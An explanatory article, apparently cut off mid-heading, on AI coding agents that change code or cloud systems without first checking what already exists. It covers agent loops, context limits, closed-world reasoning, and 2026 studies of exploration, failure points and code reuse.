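# AI agents that act without first checking what already exists

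## What it means to survey an environment before acting

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions through software tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write and repair code, run databases, and create and remove servers in rented cloud accounts. In most of these jobs, the agent starts in a place that already has things in it, such as a repository (a project's folder of code, with its history) that other people have been filling for years, or a cloud account with forty running servers. Everything the agent can read or change there is its environment. Agents sometimes change an environment before finding out what is in it. They write a function that the project already has, fix a bug that somebody fixed last week, create a database that already exists, or delete a folder because they assumed nobody needed it.

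Here, a survey means the reading and searching an agent does to learn what already exists before it changes anything. Surveys go wrong partly because of how agents work, so that comes first.

### The loop, the tools and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. Software combines the request with instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message and no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds of this loop.

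The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It supplies the tools, prompts, permissions and limits, and it runs the commands the model generates. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that "these phases blend together". The model chooses each step based on the last one, so by default it can act before it has finished gathering context, or even started.

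The same loop fits in one line of notation, which Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, set out as follows. At step t the agent has a goal g and a history Hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of observations o and actions a. It draws its next action from a policy π, which here is the language model:

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g)

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one run. In the formula, the agent's observations appear to the right of the bar, but the state of the environment does not. A file that the agent has never opened, and has not learned about in any other way, therefore cannot affect its next action. When the history lacks the relevant information, the choice depends on what the model learned in training, which is encoded in π.

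The history is nearly empty at the first step. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of the agent's permissions, any written instructions from the developer or the project, and a short note with the current folder and the name of the user's shell (the program that runs typed commands). In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file, and the model's first tool call, which prints that file, is a one-step survey.

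Some tools only read, while others create, alter or delete something. A call to the second kind is a state-changing action. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a tool's maker declare whether the tool modifies its environment, whether a modification is destructive or only additive, and whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. These labels help, but each one describes a whole tool, and a single tool can do very different things. Codex's basic tool runs any shell command, so it can list a folder or delete it. Additive changes can also cause problems, for example by duplicating something that already exists.

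How much harm a mistake does depends on which system it affects. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems.

### What the agent can hold, and for how long

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can use in one call, including both input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page on a model from September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. A big project can still be too large to fit. For example, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose repository grew to around a million lines in five months, all written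 by Codex. At a rough guess of ten tokens a line, that is ten times what the window can hold, so an agent can read only a sample of the code, and it has to share the window with the instructions, the conversation and the output of every command so far.

When the context window fills, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that this is risky because it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need, and the tokens that compaction removes are lost unless the harness has stored them elsewhere. A survey happens early in a run, so by the time the agent edits its fiftieth file, the survey may have been reduced to a line in a summary.

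An agent loses more between sessions. A model's weights do not change while it works, so the prompt is its only memory of the job, and a new session means a new prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code carries over two things, instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming" that goes through past sessions and tidies the stored notes. An agent therefore starts a new session with whatever it or a person has written down. But Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files use up context and the model follows them less reliably. A file that short cannot list the contents of a large project.

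In the forum thread *Cursor Generating Duplicate Code*, a developer using the AI code editor Cursor reported that in each new session the agent "creates its own version of a function" instead of finding and changing the existing one. The developer would discover the duplicate only later, after small edits had gone into both copies. This is one annoyed user's account, but it describes behavior one would expect from the loop.

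### Three harms in one example

Suppose a company sells weather data through a web service. The service has a rate limiter, code in a file named `throttle.py` that counts each customer's requests and refuses any beyond 100 per minute, so that no one customer can crowd out the others. The limiter keeps its counts in a small shared database and does not count requests from the company's nightly billing job. An engineer who joined last month asks an agent to add rate limiting to the service, and the agent does not check whether the service already has it.

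The agent might duplicate the limiter by writing its own version in a new file, with the same limit but separate counts. Customers notice nothing at first. Months later, somebody raises a large client's limit to 500 in `throttle.py`. The client still gets refusals after 100 requests, and an engineer spends an afternoon tracing them to the duplicate.

An agent that doesn't check what already exists might overwrite a rate limiter that is already in place. `throttle.py` is a natural name for such a file, so the agent might write its new code to that name without opening the existing file. If the old version exempted the billing job, that job would hit the new limit that night and half the invoices would not go out.

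New code might also conflict with existing code. Suppose an agent adds a rate limiter without checking whether one already exists. It gives its file a different name from the old limiter's, but both limiters keep their counts in the shared database under the customer's ID, which is the obvious label. Each request now adds two to the count. Both limiters refuse service above 100, so customers who pay for 100 requests a minute get 50.

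The agent's own tests pass every time because they start with an empty database and exercise only the new code. A small survey would have prevented all this. Web services answer an excess request with the status code 429, so searching the repository for that number finds `throttle.py` at once. The agent's right next step might then be to ask the engineer what the existing limiter fails to do, without writing any code.

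### What "not found" proves

An agent that writes a second limiter behaves as though there were no first one. The closed-world assumption, a rule in logic that treats whatever a record does not contain as false, would produce this behaviour. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) illustrates the rule with an airline's data. Airlines do not list the flights they don't run, so if the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not.

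Under the closed-world assumption, one takes a database DB of facts and rules, adds the negation ¬P(c) of every basic statement P(c) that cannot be proved from DB, and answers questions from the enlarged set. Under the open-world assumption, one uses DB alone and leaves unproved statements unknown. Reiter gives the example of a table of four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C), in which a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The question "Who does not teach B?" has no answer under the open-world assumption, because the table doesn't state who fails to teach whom. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d.

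The drawback of the closed-world assumption is that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Where the record has gaps, anything unknown is treated as false. This can even produce contradictions. Suppose a project's documentation places the rate limiter "in the gateway or in the service". Neither location follows from that sentence alone, so both are treated as false, which contradicts the documentation.

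*On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, by Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, uses a more limited closed-world assumption for sources that are complete about only part of a domain. This seems the right way to think about an agent's searches. A search of every file for the words "rate limit" establishes only whether those words occur in the repository. It doesn't establish whether there is a limiter in a file named `throttle.py`, or one that runs on separate equipment in front of the service. The records of infrastructure tools such as Terraform are limited in the same way, because they cover only the resources that the tool manages.

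Lopopolo comes close to describing an agent as a closed-world reasoner, writing that whatever it cannot bring into its context during a run "effectively doesn't exist" for it. This is partly right, but the agent's mistake differs from the database's in two ways.

Agents often fill gaps in what they know with typical values. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* discusses this kind of default alongside the closed-world assumption, using the example of a travel system that assumes a person's home town is Palo Alto unless it can work out otherwise. A model trained on a lot of code can supply a plausible file name, settings format or database column for a project it has never read. An agent can therefore rely on things that don't exist, as well as make the closed-world error of denying things that do. Lopopolo's team requires checks on incoming data so that its agents cannot build on "guessed shapes".

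The other difference matters more for surveys. Reiter's defaults apply only after an attempt to find the answer has failed. If the travel system has a rule that people live where their employer is, and it knows the employer's city, it has to use that before falling back on Palo Alto. An agent can skip the attempt. Ye and colleagues call this premature exploitation, acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the particular environment. (The comparison with logic concerns behaviour only; it does not require that anything inside the model corresponds to such a rule.)

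### Five ways a survey fails

Skipping the search is only one way to end up with two rate limiters. The sections that follow take up five, roughly in this order. In the invented example they would go like this:

1. The agent never looked. It opened the file where the new code would go and started writing.
2. It looked and missed the limiter. It searched for "rate limit", and the existing code says "throttle" throughout.
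3. It saw the limiter and did not use it. `throttle.py` came up in the search, the agent may even have read it, and it wrote a new limiter anyway.
4. It misjudged which environment it was in. It read the settings of a test copy of the service, where the limiter is off, and then changed the live one. This is a lapse of situational awareness, an agent's knowledge of where it is, what surrounds it and what its actions will affect.
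5. It relied on a picture that had gone out of date. The survey was sound at nine o'clock, a colleague added the limiter at ten, and the agent wrote its own at eleven.

The finished code can look identical in all five cases. Telling them apart requires the trajectory, which shows what the agent searched for, what came back and when. The distinction matters because a longer search helps an agent that missed the limiter but not one that had the file open.

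Agents can also find something useful and then ignore it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) tested for this by planting solutions in the agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents came across the planted solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. These figures may overstate how often agents ignore an ordinary function they are free to call, because a model trained not to cheat might have good reason to leave a planted answer alone.

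## How much coding agents read before they edit, and what they miss

Two studies from 2026 counted the reads and edits in more than 150,000 coding agent runs. Agents that read first tend to succeed more often, but it is less clear how much of that success comes from the reading. Many of the failed runs went wrong while the agent was still exploring.

### Reading first and editing first

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents built from 14 language models and 8 harnesses. All the agents worked on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets a bug report and the project's code and has to write a fix, which the benchmark then tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção wrote rules to sort every step into one of 13 types, such as browsing a whole file, searching,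 making a clean edit, making an edit that causes a syntax error, and running a test that fails.

Having every agent attempt every task matters because hard tasks distort simple comparisons. Take the length of a run. Each of the 19 agents took more steps on the tasks it failed than on the tasks it solved, by 14% to 112%, so one might think that a long run is a bad sign. But hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore also held the task fixed. For each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, they computed

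Δ(t) = (mean steps of failed runs on task t) − (mean steps of successful runs on task t)

and the result reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and on 63% of these tasks the successful runs were the longer ones. This comparison removes the effect of difficulty but leaves the differences between agents, since the stronger models account for more of the successes on any given task.

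The researchers then looked at whether agents spent their first ten steps reading or editing. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to have higher success rates (ρ = +0.68, where ρ is a correlation that runs from −1 to +1). Success rates tended to be lower for agents that spent more of those ten steps on edits (ρ = −0.78). An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, and the agents using that model solved 78–79% of the tasks. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing at step 0 and solved 15%.

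Two agents each spent 32 steps on the same bug in astropy, an astronomy library. The one using Kimi K2 browsed the code first, then tried several fixes that failed before one passed a test. The one using GPT-4 made an edit at step 1 and spent the rest of the run alternating between edits and runtime errors.

These findings are correlations, and differences in model strength could explain them. Task difficulty can't, because the agents faced the same tasks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are much older than Claude Opus 4.5. A newer model might both write better fixes and open more files first, in which case forcing GPT-4 to read for nine steps would not help it much. The study gives some reason to suspect this. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses both succeeded or both failed on 71–93% of tasks, while two agents with the same harness but different models did so on 47–88%. The sample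 is also small, with nineteen agents, several of which share a model. To test whether more reading improves results, an experiment would have to vary how much one agent reads, which Mehtiyev and Assunção did not do.

The study also tested whether agents adapt their opening steps to the task, and found that the six agents it plotted did not. Claude 3 Opus edited at step 0 whether the correct fix was small or large, and Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands harness waited until about step 9.5 in both cases. This is convincing for the agents that edit immediately, because they haven't read anything they could adapt to. The evidence is weaker for the others. The highest averages are just below ten, which suggests that the count stops at the tenth step. If so, an agent that reads for 12 steps on an easy bug and 40 on a hard one would get the same count for both. Agents also can't know the size of the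 correct fix in advance, and the study itself found that size is a poor guide to difficulty.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could watch the first ten steps and flag runs that start editing too early. The finding about fixed strategies casts doubt on this, because if an agent opens every run the same way, the monitor could use the opening to identify the agent but not to predict which of its runs will fail.

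A larger data set gives another reason not to treat the amount of reading as a score, because agents with nearly equal success rates worked differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classified the actions in 143,209 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from more recent bugs. It compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed measurably in the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring, or the number of test runs. Chance does not account for these differences, since 97% of the pairs differed on at least three of a broader set of six measures, while random halves of one agent's runs differed that much less than 1% of the time.

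So two agents can be equally good but read different amounts. This is compatible with the earlier correlation, which covers agents with success rates from 15% to 79%, because read counts separate very weak agents from strong ones better than they separate two strong ones. Read counts are also an unreliable measure of how much code an agent has seen, because one command can print several files. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 used about 24 actions per run and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol used about 13, and around 30% of the actions were reads for both. That is roughly seven reads against four, but the newer model may not have seen less code.

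### Losing the task while reading

If an agent reads the right file and misunderstands it, more reading before the first edit may not help. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to locate the step at which a run is lost. They take a failed run, restore the environment to its state after step t, and let the agent continue from there many times with fresh randomness. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

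V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, π, B − t)

where hₜ is the history up to step t, π is the agent, and B − t is what remains of a budget of 100 steps. V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, because the run failed. The drop at each step is Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with freely downloadable weights. They used SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so that each run started with a real chance of success. Each run took about 331 continuations.

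In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the first edit. In one of these runs, which involved a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, a search at step 6 led the agent toward the wrong class. Its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 before it had edited the project. Shen and colleagues think that the interpretation an agent adopts may matter more in such cases than the information it gathers.

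Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps. An agent does little except read before its first edit, so an early decisive step will nearly always be a read. The 81% figure therefore doesn't show that reading is risky, or that the agent misread something each time. The timing does show that an agent's failure can be decided while it is still reading, and that most of these runs would pass a rule that only checks whether the agent read before editing.

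The position of the decisive step is also uncertain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, with no single step responsible for half the loss. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, their procedure identified the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. "At or before the first edit" is less specific than an exact step, so it should be more reliable, but the figure of 35 out of 47 is still approximate.

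In a follow-up in the same study, the researchers identified a point in 30 of the failed runs, on average step 7, where starting over looked better than carrying on. They restarted the task from there, giving each new run only the steps that were left. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing from the old history. This suggests that an agent is sometimes better off discarding a bad survey than continuing with it, perhaps because its wrong conclusions stay in the prompt.

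People who read failed trajectories also place the trouble early. For Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, human annotators labeled 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, after a language model had drafted the labels. Half of the decisive errors happened by step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps, while the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The annotators also gave each error a cause:

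| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic verification | 3.7% |

Limited ability, outside obstacles and a few unclassified errors make up the rest. Only 3.7% of the failures count as acting before basic verification, but many of the unverified assumptions are also failures to check first. In one run, the agent's command to move into a repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. It found out 21 steps later, when Git, the program that tracks a project's history, reported that there was no repository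 there. The command `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have revealed the mistake immediately. The two categories together cover about a third of the failures. That is a reasonable upper estimate of how many a quick check might have prevented, since some of the assumptions were about the task, not the environment.

Labels made in hindsight may be unreliable, though. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in their failed runs, then measured the agent's chance of success before and after each marked step. The chance did not fall in two-thirds of cases. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop at five of the ten human-marked steps tested. The step numbers from Terminal-Bench are therefore rough. Still, reruns of a program and human readings, on different benchmarks and models, both place the damage in about the first quarter of the run.

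### Reads per edit in Claude Code

The studies so far used benchmarks, but the best-known figures from everyday work come from a complaint. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, reported on Claude Code's GitHub page (issue #42796) that the agent had become unreliable for complex engineering. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) summed up the attached analysis as showing a shift from a "research-first" to an "edit-first" style. Ben Vanik published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from Vanik's own logs. The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1, mostly from systems programming.

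Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit in the first two weeks and 2.0 by March 8–23. Over the same period, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. This share is a better measure of acting without checking, because an agent can have a low read-to-edit ratio for good reasons, such as making five changes to one file it has read, while editing an unread file is hard to justify. The report links such edits to new code inserted between a function and the comment describing it, and to logic that duplicated code elsewhere in the same file. The user also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

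Anthropic published its own explanation later that month. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of many users to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort, a setting for how much the model reasons, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released an update with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
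- On April 16, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It withdrew the instruction on April 20, after a test showed a 3% drop in quality.

The update does not discuss reads per edit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) comments that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report "align closely with the three causes". The weekly figures in the report don't bear this out for the ratio:

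| Week starting | Reads per edit | Change to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, with adaptive thinking |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug that deleted reasoning |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

The ratio had already fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 by the week of February 16, about two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. That was more than four-fifths of its total fall to 2.0. The lower effort setting could have contributed to the rest of the fall in March. The bug appeared after March 23, the end of the period that averaged 2.0, and could have affected only the last week or so of the logs. The word limit came two weeks after the logs end.

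Even in March, the effort setting was probably not the main cause. Badertdinov and Golubev ran a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code at four effort levels on the same 110 tasks. Dividing the share of actions that were reads by the share that changed files gives 1.17 at low effort, 1.35 at medium, 1.40 at high and 1.64 at the highest. The ratio rises with effort, but going from high to medium lowers it by only about 3%. The effect may be different for another model, or for long sessions of systems programming rather than short bug fixes, but it would have to be much larger to produce a fall of 70%.

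Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, mentioned a change whose date better fits the drop in the ratio. In a reply to the complaint, he wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had arrived on February 9 with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. The ratio fell by almost half the following week. Cherny said this change could have affected the depth of reasoning, but he did not discuss reading. He also disputed the complaint's theory that the cause was a setting that removed the model's reasoning from the logs, saying that the setting only hides the reasoning from view.

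The starting ratio of 6.6 is also unreliable. Going by the report's percentages, the first two weeks contain only about 1,200 edits, compared with roughly 15,000 in March 8–23. The figure of 21.8 comes from three days, and most of the January logs are gone because Claude deleted them. The user's work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, but by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. An agent finding its way around old code should read more than one writing new code to a plan, so a change of task could change the ratio even if the agent stayed the same. The March expansion came too late to explain the fall in mid-February, but a less obvious change in the work might have happened then.

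Counting calls to a harness's built-in reading tool could miss a lot of reading, because agents can also read files with ordinary shell commands. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 used the built-in tool for 90.5% of its reads in Claude Code, but used the equivalent tool for only 5.5% in a more basic harness. A count of tool calls is therefore a tolerable measure of reading within Claude Code but useless for comparing harnesses.

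Claude Code probably did start reading less on these projects, and Anthropic's three changes probably didn't cause it. One user's logs aren't enough to tell whether the cause was the new model or the work.

### Whether the search finds the right code

Counting the files an agent reads doesn't show whether it read the right ones. An agent may open nine files and still miss the one that contains the function it needed. To measure what an agent missed, researchers need a list of the code it should have found, often called the gold context.

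The easiest such list to get is the set of files that the human fix changed. This leaves out code that a developer needs to read but not to change. An engineer who adds a new kind of customer to the weather service from the earlier example might edit only the accounts file, but would have to read `throttle.py` to learn how the limits work. ContextBench, a benchmark for how well coding agents find relevant code, instead uses the code that human annotators marked as relevant to each task.

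SWE-Explore scores the search separately from the repair, on 848 issues from 203 repositories. The system under test returns a ranked list of code regions, and the scoring limits the total number of lines. The system therefore has to put the important regions first, and can't get a perfect score by returning the whole repository.

The basic quantities are recall, the share of the relevant code that the agent found, and precision, the share of what it returned that was relevant. If G is the set of relevant lines and R is the set of lines that the agent returned within the limit, then

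recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|  and  precision = |R ∩ G| / |R|

Suppose that 60 lines matter for a change to the rate limiter: 40 of the 160 lines in `throttle.py`, and a 20-line block in a settings file that exempts the billing job so that invoices can go out. The limit is 200 lines. An agent that ranks all of `throttle.py` first and an irrelevant file second reaches the limit with only 40 relevant lines, so its recall is 67% and its precision is 20%. If it ranks the settings block second and stops there, recall rises to 100% and precision to 33%.

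One can also calculate recall by file, which is more forgiving because a file counts as found even if the agent saw only one function in it. The gap between the two measures probably matters more than it used to. In a basic harness, Badertdinov and Golubev found that `sed -n`, a command usually used to print a chosen range of lines, accounted for 6.9% of reads by Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% of reads by Claude Opus 5. Reading in slices saves room in the context window, but it makes opening a file a less and less reliable sign of what the agent saw.

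Coding agents that fail a task have often found the right file. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, even though the correct fix for each changes ten lines or fewer in a single file. The best agents found that file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10.

One of these tasks concerns matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution internally on some high-resolution screens. A bug doubles it again each time the figure is saved and reloaded. The correct fix is three lines in the code that prepares a figure for saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but edited four files of display code to try to prevent the doubling altogether. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to this kind of misjudgment about where in the program a fix belongs. A closer look at how the library saves figures might have helped, but it isn't clear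 that a better search tool would have.

Results from well-known projects also call for caution because popular open-source code such as matplotlib is all over the public internet, and a model may have learned where things are before it opens a file. In September 2026, researchers tested this by giving agents altered versions of familiar repositories. Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and most of the agents' additional actions were exploration. The extra exploration suggests that the agents had been relying on memory of the original code, though some of the drop in success could have another cause if the alterations also made the code harder to follow for a reader who had never seen the original. An agent that makes two or three reads before its first edit therefore probably knows less about a company's private repository, which the model has no memory of, than it would about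 matplotlib.

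## Rewriting code that already exists

An agent that doesn't know about a function will often write it again, and an agent that has read the function sometimes does too. The project then contains two versions of the same logic. The extra lines do little harm by themselves, but the duplication causes problems when somebody changes or fixes one version and has no reason to look for the other, as with the weather service's two rate limiters.

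Programmers call such copies clones and sort them by how closely they match. A Type-1 clone is an exact copy, a Type-2 clone is a copy with different names, and a Type-4 clone, the loosest match, does the same job with different code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect language models to produce mostly Type-4 clones, whereas people often copy and paste. If they are right, a tool that looks for repeated text will miss most of what agents duplicate.

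Behavioral tests don't detect code clones of any type. Suppose a new function reports how many requests a customer has left this minute. One version reads the count from the existing limiter, and another reimplements the counting. Both return 40 for a customer who has made 60 of 100 requests, so both pass. Their results will differ only after somebody changes one of them. Benchmarks that score agents by running tests therefore give both versions the same score.

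### How RepoReuse measures reuse

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that scores reuse separately from correctness. It has 75 chains of five programming tasks, or turns, set in five established Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each turn the agent adds a file containing three new functions, which stays there for the rest of the chain. By turn 5 the library can contain twelve functions that the agent wrote. Each turn is a new session, so the agent has no memory of writing them.

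To score reuse, Ma and colleagues need a list of the functions the agent should have called. Their software first maps which functions in the library call which others. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then starts at an internal function that the library's public interface doesn't expose, follows the map one call at a time, and collects a few functions that could serve a single task. It uses these to write a requirement, a reference solution and a set of tests. The requirement describes behavior without naming the library functions, because an agent could otherwise find them with a text search. The software runs the reference solution to get the correct outputs for the tests, and rejects the turn if the solution doesn't call the functions the model collected.

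A turn's reuse targets are the existing functions that its reference solution calls. From turn 2 onward, the model starts its walk from the previous turn's code, so later tasks build on earlier ones. These turns average 1.9 targets from the library and 2.4 from the agent's earlier turns.

Before the first turn, Ma and colleagues delete the library's tests and Git history, which an agent could use to avoid exploring the library. From turn 2, the requirement ends with a note that encourages the agent to reuse its earlier functions and lists their inputs, outputs and behavior, but not their code. The general instructions also tell the agent to find and reuse existing modules "where it makes sense", and forbid it to modify existing files. Agents without such instructions may well reuse less than the results below suggest.

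The study pairs four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) with two harnesses, for a total of eight combinations and 3,000 turns. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

If Tₜ is the set of reuse targets in turn t, then

recall(t) = |{f ∈ Tₜ : the agent read f during turn t}| / |Tₜ|

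reuse(t) = |{f ∈ Tₜ : the agent's new code calls f}| / |Tₜ|

Ma and colleagues compute recall and reuse for both library functions and the agent's own functions. Recall is lenient, because seeing a single line of a function's body counts as reading it. Reuse is stricter, because the agent gets no credit if it writes a new function with the target's name and calls that instead.

The third measure is the duplicated-chain rate, the share of chains in which the agent has re-implemented at least one target so far:

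C_dup(t) = (chains with a re-implemented target in any of turns 1 to t) / (all chains)

It is difficult to decide whether new code re-implements an existing function, and Ma and colleagues use a simple rule. They count new code as re-implementing a target function if it does not call the target but calls at least 80% of the functions the target calls, excluding Python's built-in functions. The rule applies only to targets that call at least three such functions.

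Suppose `throttle.py` has a function `allow_request`, which calls five helpers: `get_customer`, `is_exempt`, `load_count`, `save_count` and `log_refusal`. An agent then writes `check_quota` to do the same job.

| What `check_quota` calls | Share of the helpers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `allow_request` itself | not relevant | Reuse |
| Four of the five helpers | 80% | Re-implementation |
| Three of the five helpers | 60% | Neither |
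| None, because the agent rewrote the helpers too | 0% | Neither |

The rule misses the last row, even though it is the most thorough duplicate. It also misses small functions. If `seconds_left` calls only two helpers, `load_count` and `window_start`, an agent could paste it into twenty files without affecting C_dup. The minimum of three makes some sense, since two unrelated functions can easily share a couple of common helpers. The rule can also count code that isn't a duplicate. A monthly usage report might need the same four helpers as `allow_request` and would then count as a copy of it. C_dup therefore tracks one recognizable pattern of duplication and probably misses much of the rest.

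An example from the study shows how hard the judgment is. In turn 4 of a seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that subtracts each group's average from the numbers in that group, and it passed every test. Turn 5 asked for summaries of these centered numbers by category, and the note listed the turn-4 function. The agent read that function in full, then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line file. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines. The agent's version passed all ten tests, but it grouped rows by hand, while the turn-4 function used seaborn's `GroupBy` class. The two may therefore share too few calls for the 80% rule to count even this case.

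### Finding code and using it

Averaged over the eight combinations, the measures changed as follows between the start and the end of a chain:

| Measure | Start | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets that it reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions that it reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a re-implementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

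Agents rarely failed to find their own functions. Every combination read at least 98.9% of these targets, which is unsurprising because the note gave their locations. Agents had therefore opened nearly all of the 30.9% that they failed to reuse in turn 5.

In turn 1, agents had read more than half of the library functions they failed to reuse. They read 83.6% of the target functions and called 64.5%, so they must have read at least 19% without calling them.

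By turn 5 the order had flipped. Agents called 61.2% of the library targets and read 35.4%, so they called at least a quarter of the targets without opening them in that turn. Ma and colleagues think that agents probably picked up the calls from their own earlier code. If a file from turn 2 contains the line `allow_request(customer)`, an agent that reads the file in turn 5 can copy the call without opening `throttle.py`. Calls to a library as popular as seaborn may also come from the model's training data.

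This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that agents progressively stop exploring the repository. They read much less of the library, but recall fell 48 points while reuse fell only about 3. Calling a function without reading it can be risky, and Ma and colleagues designed the tasks to depend on internal conventions that aren't visible from a function's inputs and outputs. Yet pass rates barely changed between turns, so skipping the reading does not seem to have hurt the agents' results much.

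The decline in agents' reuse of their own functions is better evidence of a problem, though some of that decline may be reasonable. The target functions are the ones that GPT-5.6 Sol's solution happened to call, and an agent may have found another good way to use the existing code. The number of earlier functions to choose from also grows from three in turn 2 to twelve in turn 5.

A third possibility is that the agent's earlier functions didn't work. Agents passed all the tests in only 47% of turns on average, and a chain continues after a failure, so an agent may be working with its own broken code. The reference solution, by contrast, always builds on functions that passed. An agent that notices a bug in its turn-3 function and writes a new one leaves redundant code behind, but it is right not to reuse the old function. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, which solved the most turns in OpenCode (72.3%),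 also reused the most of its own code (86.4%), while Qwen3.7-plus solved 30.4% and reused 67.8%. This pattern would appear if agents avoid broken code, but also if stronger models are better at both solving turns and reusing code. Broken code also can't explain the seaborn example, where the agent ignored a function that had passed every test.

The model affected reuse of library functions more than the harness did. Reuse ranged from 48.9% to 75.7% across all combinations of model and harness. Switching harnesses changed it by less than two percentage points for three of the models and by about seven for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash.

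### Why the number of duplicated chains rises

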